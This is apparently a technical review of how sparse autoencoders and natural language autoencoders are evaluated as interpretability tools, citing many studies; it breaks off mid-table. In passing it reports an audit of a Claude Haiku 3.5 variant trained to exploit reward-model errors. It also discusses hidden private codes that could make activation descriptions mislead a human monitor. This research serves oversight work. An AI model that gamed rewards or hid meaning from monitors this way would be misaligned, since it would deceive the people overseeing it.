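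The test also assumes that the true features are close to perpendicular. If a language model represents "dog" and "wolf" with similar directions because they have similar consequences, a correct dictionary would contain similar latents for them, and a worse dictionary might have the lowest average similarity. The agreement with probe accuracy is some evidence that this isn't a serious problem near 200.

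### Recovering 3,200 features

The 50-feature dataset has fewer features than dimensions, so it doesn't involve superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder dataset, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features are active on each input, independently of one another. The SAEs had the correct width and a target L0 of 20, so mixing should not have resulted from having too few latents or too few active at once.

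In one version, all the features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, with an explained variance of about 0.67. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In the other version, the most common features occurred about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four architectures reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most common.

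Training a sparse autoencoder to maximize explained variance puts little pressure on it to learn rare features. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of the variance, and the rarer half account for less than 1% in total.

Frequency can't explain the failures in the version where all features are equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions because it limits the number of active latents on every input. The task is also difficult for an encoder that takes only one dot product per latent. If every active feature has a magnitude of 1, the dot product of the activation with an active feature's direction is about 1. Random directions in 100 dimensions have cosines of around ±0.1, so for an inactive feature, the 20 active ones produce a dot product with a typical size of 0.1 × √20, or 0.45. For about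 1% of the inactive features, or 40 of them, the dot product will exceed 1 by chance. Even with the right dictionary, such an encoder would often activate the wrong latents, so the right dictionary may have little advantage in reconstruction.

TopK also did best when Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, which has correlated features.

### Random baselines on real activations

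Without known features, researchers judge SAEs for language models by several indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether these measures can distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. They made three such baselines:

- a *frozen decoder*, in which the latents' directions stay at random values while the encoder learns
- a *frozen encoder*, in which the patterns that activate each latent come from random directions while the thresholds and the decoder learn
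- a *soft-frozen decoder*, in which each latent's direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing column gives the accuracy of single-latent probes, for which chance is 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers replace some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer for which language people there speak.

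| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also had a language model describe what activates each latent, then tested how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. Latents scored 0.90 on average in the fully trained SAE and 0.88 in the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

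Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline is best on each measure, and no single baseline comes close to it on every measure. In their significance tests across layers and models, the trained SAEs had higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing accuracy in 21, and better causal editing in 20.

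The baselines also learn more than the word "frozen" suggests. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder is still trained, so each latent can learn to activate on a sensible concept even though its output direction is random. When the decoder is soft-frozen, a latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02, so the latent can move a long way towards a real feature.

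Korznikov and colleagues tried stricter limits. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.3 with a chosen feature, explained variance fell to 0.691, but probing accuracy was still 0.637 and the editing score 0.681. A researcher who saw only the probing and editing results would have little reason to suspect that the directions were mostly random. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, almost any label will have some that predict it, for the same reason that the best of 1,000 useless latents can look good on a small sample.

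TopK had no special advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions were also competitive. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success on synthetic data depended on the simplified setup. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

### Conditions for recovery

Recovering features means finding both their directions and how active each one is on a given input. An SAE can get the directions right and the activations wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features that lie in two dimensions. One feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the other.

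| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.2) |
| SAE's values | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | (0.5, 0.2) |

The reconstruction is exact, but the squared error in the feature values is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The strongest feature looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 is missing. No other method could do better from this activation alone, because both rows produce it. The SAE's answer is right only if features 2 and 3 are never active together.

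Cui and colleagues prove that when features are so sparse that almost no input has more than one, the true directions are the best solution and the SAE recovers the right values. If the SAE has as many latents as features, this solution is unique except for the order of the latents. For less sparse data, they propose giving less weight to errors in the dimensions that many features share.

Having one active feature at a time is a very strict condition, and older results on sparse representations are sometimes more generous. A theorem by Donoho and Elad guarantees that an activation has only one explanation with k active features if

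k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

where μ is the largest cosine, in absolute value, between any two feature directions. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, μ is about 0.5, so even this guarantee covers only one active feature. TopK learned nearly all the directions with 20 active, which shows that an SAE can succeed well outside the range of these guarantees.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove a more useful positive result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. Their SAE training method recovers every feature if each activation is a sparse sum of features with non-negative weights and the data meet some further conditions. The method adjusts each latent's bias so that the latent is active neither too often nor too rarely. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an improved version reconstructed activations as well as the best alternatives at the same sparsity and learned more consistent latents across runs than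 TopK. The experiment can't confirm that the method recovered Qwen's true features, because nobody knows what they are.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask that independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and the same latent values. Researchers can check this without knowing the true features. The paper's proof shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable latent values, because some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct the data equally well with different active latents.

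This happens when latents that are active together have similar directions. If two latents have a cosine of 0.99 and should both have a value of 1, an encoder could give them values of 2 and 0 instead. The squared error would be 0.02, only 0.5% of the vector's squared length. Nelson and colleagues show that the latent values are nearly unique if, for every pair of inputs in the data, the latents active on either one are close to perpendicular as a group. The guarantee also requires low reconstruction error, plenty of data and enough variety in which latents occur together. A modified TopK SAE based on this analysis had lower error and was more stable.

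All these results assume that a feature is a single direction whose strength varies. Some concepts in language models seem to lie on a circle instead, and an SAE has to cover the circle with several latents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an SAE can still return a reconstruction when the features violate its assumptions, so a good score doesn't show that the assumptions hold.

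### Agreement between training runs

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions both best matched the same latent in the larger run, with cosine similarities above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

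| Training tokens | Reproduced latents, BatchTopK | Reproduced latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already close to its level at 500 million, and at 5 million it was only modestly worse. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction stopped improving would therefore get mostly different latents from those of a longer run.

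The true rate of agreement may be lower. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe in detail, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that latents stay close to their starting directions early in training, so a shared start could account for some of the matches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on identical data learn substantially different latents if their random starting weights differ.

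Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than disagreement. If two runs learn different latents, at least one hasn't found the true features. But runs can also agree on a wrong latent. In the case with one latent for a parent and a child feature, every successful run should learn the same mixture, f₁ + 0.30f₂.

### Whether there are true features to recover

Calling that mixture wrong assumes that the parent and the child are the right units. They are in the synthetic data, because the researchers built the activations from them, but we don't know in advance which units make up a language model's activations. In the synthetic data, a quarter of the inputs that contain the parent also contain the child, so the average activation across all inputs with the parent is f₁ + 0.25f₂, close to what the latent learned. If the parent is "dog" and the child is "poodle", one could describe the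 latent as representing a typical dog. Whether a language model has separate features for the two depends on whether its later layers use them separately, which reconstruction error doesn't measure.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs can be useful even if they represent particular concepts poorly. They accept that SAEs often lose to simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. On 113 classification tasks in one evaluation, probes on SAE latents did no better than probes on the original activations. They expect this because a reconstruction contains less information than the original. But researchers have to name a concept before they can train an ordinary probe for it, while an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to test. For instance, researchers have used SAEs to find properties of news headlines that predict how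 many people click on them.

A latent can help a researcher form a hypothesis without matching a true feature exactly. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label new headlines for that property and test the idea without using the latent again. A latent that mixed protests with a little of something else might have led to the same idea. Missing features are a bigger problem, because researchers can't get a concept from an SAE if none of its latents represent it. In the tests with 3,200 features of unequal frequency, most of the rare ones had no matching latent.

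## Text descriptions trained to reconstruct activations

A researcher usually has to study the inputs that most activate a latent to find out what it represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removes this step by using English text as the code. The method, developed at Anthropic, trains one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The main training goal is accurate reconstruction, but the descriptions also became more informative during training. Some helped the researchers trace faults in Anthropic's models, though the descriptions also contained many false details.

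### The two models

The first model, the *verbaliser*, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes a few short passages. The second, the *reconstructor*, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the text and outputs a vector. Writing h for the activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

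‖h − AR(z)‖².

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is one minus the FVU.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser's basic reward is −‖h − AR(z)‖², where h is the activation and AR(z) is the reconstruction from the description z. For open models, the program samples several descriptions of each activation and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

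This loss does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser's output degenerated into garbled text while FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes summaries listing the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from the word probabilities it had after the warm start.

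FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. It grew roughly logarithmically with the number of steps, so each doubling of the step count added about the same amount.

### Activations of unit length

Before computing the loss, the program scales every activation to length 1, so a few tokens with massive activations can't dominate the loss through their length. The released code scales the reconstruction too, so the squared error equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors.

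Even after scaling, some directions within an activation affect the error more than others. If truth accounts for 1% of a scaled activation's squared length and topic for the rest, omitting truth gives a squared error of only about 0.01, and reversing it gives 0.04. A reconstruction perpendicular to the activation has a squared error of 2.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out another limit, which is that an informative description may not reduce the reconstruction error. If μ is the average of the activations that could have produced a description, the lowest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of the remaining possibilities is still zero, so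 the expected error stays at 2 and the verbaliser isn't rewarded for writing that description.

### Whether the descriptions became more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions for three Claude models in five settings with known answers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) explains one of them, in which the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions and a black square always marks either the correct option or a wrong one. The test is whether the descriptions reveal which kind of option the square marks. Performance on the five tests improved as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

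FVE was less useful for comparing models. The Opus 4.6 descriptions had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The tests don't show that descriptions contain anything beyond the input text, since a language model that read the text would probably do well on all of them.

Bazzani and Mossing found better evidence of this with Qwen3-8B. They asked the model to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions brought out information that the model had encoded but didn't use when asked directly.

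Their results also show that FVE can stop being a good guide as training continues. All the scores they tracked rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and mentioned plausible methods for solving maths problems less often. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may have replaced this information with details that help reconstruction more.

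Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, independently developed a similar method and was more sceptical of its output. On Qwen3-8B, reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, and descriptions identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes on the activations beat the descriptions on all six classification tasks. For multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a probe could read the answer's first digit every time, while the descriptions contained it only 52% of the time. Chalnev argues that the objective rewards guessing the surrounding text, because any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state scores well.

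### True themes and false details

In one of Chalnev's examples, the input is about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description is about Sarah giving away marbles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern with a passage about Korean historical records, where the verbaliser correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Judges accepted 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named things and 24% about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

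The false-claim rate stayed roughly flat during training of the Claude verbalisers, but when Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased along with FVE. A combined index of the two had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 with FVE, though any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. In the four open-model versions that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text, but unsupported claims aren't always false.

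The descriptions were still becoming more useful. Lek and colleagues compared descriptions of similar texts that give different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, a text's own description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the other text's description did. A few hundred steps later, its own description made the correct answer three to eleven times as probable.

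### What a false detail costs

One possible explanation is that a wrong detail barely affects reconstruction. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this on Anthropic's released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false ones. Only about 2% of the replacements clearly worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

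The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that replacing every name, number and quotation at once with another of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by 0.072. Yet about 90% of the original details were false. The results are compatible because several details can carry the same information. Some replacements also changed the theme, such as "Stripe Payment" for "Bing Maps".

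False details can therefore help reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this by deleting claims from the descriptions, though the differences were noisy. Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false one.

This is probably because the reconstructor learns from the verbaliser's own text, though these tests don't establish this. If the verbaliser writes the name of one Korean king whenever a passage concerns any king of that dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of the dynasty. The name then helps reconstruction even when the passage is about a different king. The warm start may also contribute, because its prompt encourages specific examples from the text. The verbaliser learns to write such details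 even when the activation doesn't contain them.

Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "true" and "false" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions would get the facts backwards. The warm start and the penalty make such a code less likely, but it can't be detected from the reconstruction error.

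Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in practice. Paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. But Dingeto found private codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic data, where the reconstructor relied on false wording that an independently trained reconstructor couldn't use.

### A warm start on false summaries

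Zhang and Turner tested how much of the descriptions' accuracy comes from the warm start. They trained one verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B on normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE from Claude's summaries, before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Final FVE from the verbaliser's descriptions | 0.70 | 0.68 |
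| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two verbalisers' final FVEs are almost equal, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning did remove content that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps.

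Part of the explanation is that Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly. In the standard format, the final paragraph describes the last token. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a forum post on Gemma 3 12B, reports that removing this paragraph damaged reconstruction much more than removing the other two. Zhang and Turner trained a version on final paragraphs alone and got an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing got 0.64 on Qwen3-8B by giving a reconstructor just the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description. A verbaliser could therefore reach an FVE in the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report by quoting the end of the text, which an auditor can already read.

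### Changing the reward

If accurate and inaccurate descriptions can reconstruct an activation equally well, an extra reward for accuracy needn't reduce FVE. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a reward for names and numbers that appear in the input. Over 800 further steps, the share of names and numbers that appeared in the input rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE went from 0.413 to 0.419. Judge models preferred the new descriptions 84% of the time. The original reinforcement learning had more than doubled FVE, but the judges preferred the descriptions from after it to earlier ones only 54.5% of the time, close to chance. The new reward checks only for exact matches, so a verbaliser could also earn it by copying words.

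Bazzani and Mossing rewarded claims that a judge model could verify. Using this reward for the last 50 steps made the descriptions more accurate, but using it throughout training made them vague.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. A description that says only that the activation points either left or right now helps, because the noisy copy can indicate which. The table compares Flow-NLA with their standard version.

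| Model | Training | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% |

Useful descriptions therefore don't require quite so many unsupported claims, but most claims were still unsupported.

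### Checks that don't rely on reconstruction

A high FVE can't show that the model uses what a description mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether it does by editing descriptions and using them to change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", descriptions of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words too, and reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't work on Opus 4.6, but it did work on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer known to be involved in planning rhymes.

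In another test, the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture what the model believes. Šekrst and Geld reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the added vector might act like a new instruction. The test shows that the edited direction influences the answer, but it doesn't show whether that direction represents a belief.

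Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some examples in the training data paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. The descriptions only had to suggest a hypothesis that the researchers could check against the data, so false details did little harm.

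False details matter more when the description is the only evidence. Denamganaï wrote true accounts of conversations and false versions that changed one or two claims, then asked a language model to rank them using either the descriptions or the transcripts. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the model scored 12% with Qwen descriptions, about 25% with Gemma descriptions, and 92% to 100% with the transcripts. It was much better at using the descriptions to identify which conversation an account belonged to.

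The most demanding check was an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in a *reward model*, a model that scores answers during training. Haiku's training data included invented documents about a study of these errors. Automated auditors with access to the verbaliser could identify the root cause of its behaviour without searching the training data, but giving auditors an SAE didn't reliably help.

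The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have learned about the invented study from the same documents. Its descriptions could have come partly from its own knowledge instead of the activation. Either source is useful to an auditor trying to find out what a model has learned, but we can't conclude from the audit that the activation contained everything in the descriptions.

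## Scoring learned features against known labels

Researchers could check whether the auditors of Haiku 3.5 were right because they had trained the behaviour into the model themselves. They can score learned features in the same way if they know the correct value of a property on every input. Label error then can't raise a score, but a feature can still score highly by tracking a proxy. The meaning of a high score also depends on how researchers compute it.

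### Five scores

The most common score is the R² of a probe on the whole representation, or the probe's accuracy if the labels are binary. The score is high whenever some weighted sum of the latents predicts the label, regardless of how the information is divided among them.

To test whether one latent matches the property, a researcher can instead score each latent separately and report the best score. This score is low if the information is spread across several latents.

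With a list of known features, a researcher can pair each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The average similarity of the pairs is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). Some papers measure similarity by the absolute correlation between the latent's values and the feature's. *SynthSAEBench* uses the absolute cosine between their directions, which doesn't depend on when the latent is active. Neither version counts unpaired features.

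*F1* applies to features that are either present or absent. Precision is the share of a latent's activations where the feature was present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent was active. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is more informative than accuracy for rare features. If a feature occurs on one input in 2,000, a latent that never activates is 99.95% accurate but has an F1 of 0. F1 doesn't depend on how strongly the latent activates.

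*Uniqueness* measures whether latents duplicate one another. The researcher finds the known feature closest to each latent, counts the distinct features, and divides by the number of latents. If 100 latents match only 60 distinct features, uniqueness is 0.6. Uniqueness can be 1 even if every match is poor.

### Two rotated latents

Let truth T and popularity P be independent, each with variance 1. A network computes two latents, u = 0.8T + 0.6P and v = 0.8P − 0.6T, a rotation of the two features by about 37 degrees. A probe on both latents recovers truth exactly, since T = 0.8u − 0.6v.

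| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| R² for truth, both latents | 1.00 |
| R² for truth, best single latent | 0.64 |
| MCC | 0.80 |
| Uniqueness | 1.00 |

The probe scores perfectly even though neither latent represents truth or popularity alone. The probe can be used as a truth detector, but a researcher who reads u as "the truth latent" will be wrong whenever a false statement is popular enough.

An MCC of 0.80 is weaker evidence of a match than it appears, because no rotation of two independent features can bring it below 0.71. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) reports MCC where its theory predicts that single coordinates match single features, and R² where the theory predicts only that a group of coordinates contains the right information.

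Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such scores on representations they built by hand, so any misleading score came from the measure, not from training. They prove that MCC approaches 1 even for mixed latents when the true features are strongly correlated. In the rotated example, with the latents kept as the same mixtures, MCC rises from 0.80 to 0.84 as the correlation between truth and popularity increases from 0 to 0.9, and it reaches 0.96 at a correlation of 0.99.

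MCC can also be high when features are missing. A representation that kept only one of ten independent features still had an MCC of 1, while R² averaged over the ten was about 0.1. But MCC is too low when several latents jointly encode one feature, as when two latents give the sine and cosine of an angle. R² can also be too low. In an electrical circuit, voltage is the product of current and resistance, so a representation that keeps those two loses no information by omitting voltage, but its R² will be lower if the probe fails to learn the multiplication.

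Random numbers can produce a high MCC in a small sample. Joshi and colleagues got an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise with twice as many samples as latents and as many latents as features, while held-out R² stayed near zero. They advise against trusting MCC when there are fewer than about ten samples per latent. Their formula for the chance level, roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m latents and n samples, suggests that the number of samples matters more than the number of samples per latent. For 4,096 latents and 300 texts as samples, the formula gives only about 0.24, although there are almost 14 latents per text.

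### A proxy can score 0.81 on perfect labels

Suppose that every truth label is correct, and that truth and popularity correlate at 0.9 in the sample. A feature equal to popularity then has an R² of 0.9², or 0.81, against the truth labels. On a test set where truth and popularity are independent, its R² is 0 if the researcher refits the readout, and −0.81 if the researcher keeps the old readout of 0.9 times popularity.

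| Feature | R², truth and popularity correlate at 0.9 | R², truth and popularity independent |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading of truth | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Popularity | 0.81 | 0 |
| Truth plus popularity | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In the first sample, the feature that best suits a researcher who wants to track only truth ranks last of the three. An R² above 0.81 rules out a feature that tracks popularity alone, but a feature that tracks popularity as much as truth can still have an R² of 0.95. Barez and colleagues give an example from grammar, where a probe for a word's part of speech may detect how common the word is.

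The researcher may already have enough data to tell the features apart. If half the statements are true and half are popular, a correlation of 0.9 means that truth and popularity agree on 95% of statements. Among 1,000 statements, 50 will be either true but unpopular or false but popular. Adding 50 statements on which truth and popularity agree, half of them true and half false, gives a test set of 100 in which the two are uncorrelated. This would be impossible if the correlation were 1, because truth and popularity would agree on every statement.

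### A benchmark with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features to score against. *SynthSAEBench* instead generates artificial activations from a known set of features. Its standard version has 16,384 features, each with a random direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a random strength. On average, 34 features are present in each activation.

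The features occur in realistic patterns. The most common is present on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees of parent and child features. Two children of the same parent never occur together, just as no animal is both a dog and a bird. Some features are also correlated across trees. Because the program records each feature's direction and every input where it occurs, a researcher can compute explained variance, MCC and F1 for the same SAE and see whether they agree.

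Explained variance often disagrees with MCC and F1 about which SAEs are best. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. Squeezing the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, raised the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs while lowering their MCC and F1. The more flexible encoder in Matching Pursuit SAEs seems to use accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

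MCC and F1 can also diverge. When feature strengths varied more, MCC rose for every type of SAE and F1 fell. The SAEs learned the feature directions more easily, but weak occurrences of a feature were harder to distinguish from overlap with other features.

No SAE had an F1 above about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs failed to isolate it. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, too few to give every feature its own, so squared error favours latents that mix features. *SynthSAEBench* treats this as part of the challenge, since SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow.

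The paper describes the benchmark as a minimum test, because every feature in it is a direction, as SAEs assume. An SAE that fails here would then have little hope on a language model, but only if real features are at least as hard to separate. The paper estimates that its directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features Gemma has or how they are correlated.

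### An audit of the usual measures

Most comparisons of SAEs on language models rely on the indirect measures in SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these measures. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*.

Two of the measures train probes on a few latents, one using five datasets and the other, called sae-probes, using 113. A third tests how well text descriptions predict a latent's activity, and a fourth, RAVEL, is the editing test in which Tokyo's latent values replace those for Paris. The other two remove latents and measure the effect on probes:

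- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe for one property, such as profession, trained on data where gender reveals the profession. The program removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much the probe improves on balanced data.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to the probe for one profession and measures how much more this damages that probe than the probes for other professions.

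SCR is meant to address the problem in the last example, where a proxy accompanies the label throughout the training data. A reliable version of SCR would be very useful.

In the first test, Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them. The second test followed four very different SAEs through training. It compared the spread of their average scores with the fluctuations between saved versions of the same SAE, giving a signal-to-noise ratio, and showed whether scores improved with training. The third ranked 35 SAEs trained on *SynthSAEBench* by each measure and correlated those rankings with the ranking by true MCC. A dash means the audit gives no separate figure.

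| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio | Trend during training | Rank correlation with true MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | – | 14.2 | Improves | – |
| Probes on few latents, 113 datasets | 0.004–0.008 | 5.4–6.6 | Improves | – |
| Probes on few latents, 5 datasets | 0.012–0.035 | Up to 4.2 | Improves | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.004 | 2.6 | Improves | – |
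| Text descriptions | 0.016 | 1.8 | Improves | – |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.031 | 3.5–3.9 | Worsens for 2 of 4 SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.086 | 1.5 | Worsens | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.04 | 1.1–1.6 | Improves | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.039 | 1.1–1.6 | Worsens | 0.60 |

TPP with ten latents removed averaged only 0.025 in the first test, which was less than the smallest reliable difference. It also tracked true MCC better on features that the SAEs were too narrow to cover (0.42) than on the ones they should have learned (−0.03), the reverse of what a measure of SAE quality should do.

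Chanin also built a perfect SAE, or *oracle*, from 4,096 true directions and their true activations. With the standard ten latents removed, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle uses only one or two latents for the spurious property, so removing ten also removes latents for other things. That would fit the negative correlation with 500 removed, where a better SAE would lose more useful latents. The result also depended on the artificial data. In three variants of the benchmark with five trained SAEs each, SCR's correlation with true MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

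Probes on a few latents did much better but had trouble telling good SAEs apart. With 16 latents, the probes detected a single feature with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though the SAEs' true MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

As a further check, Chanin made two damaged versions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One had its latents' output directions shuffled, so each latent activated on the right inputs but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. The other had random weights.

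| SAE | Probes, few datasets | Probes, many datasets | Text descriptions | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
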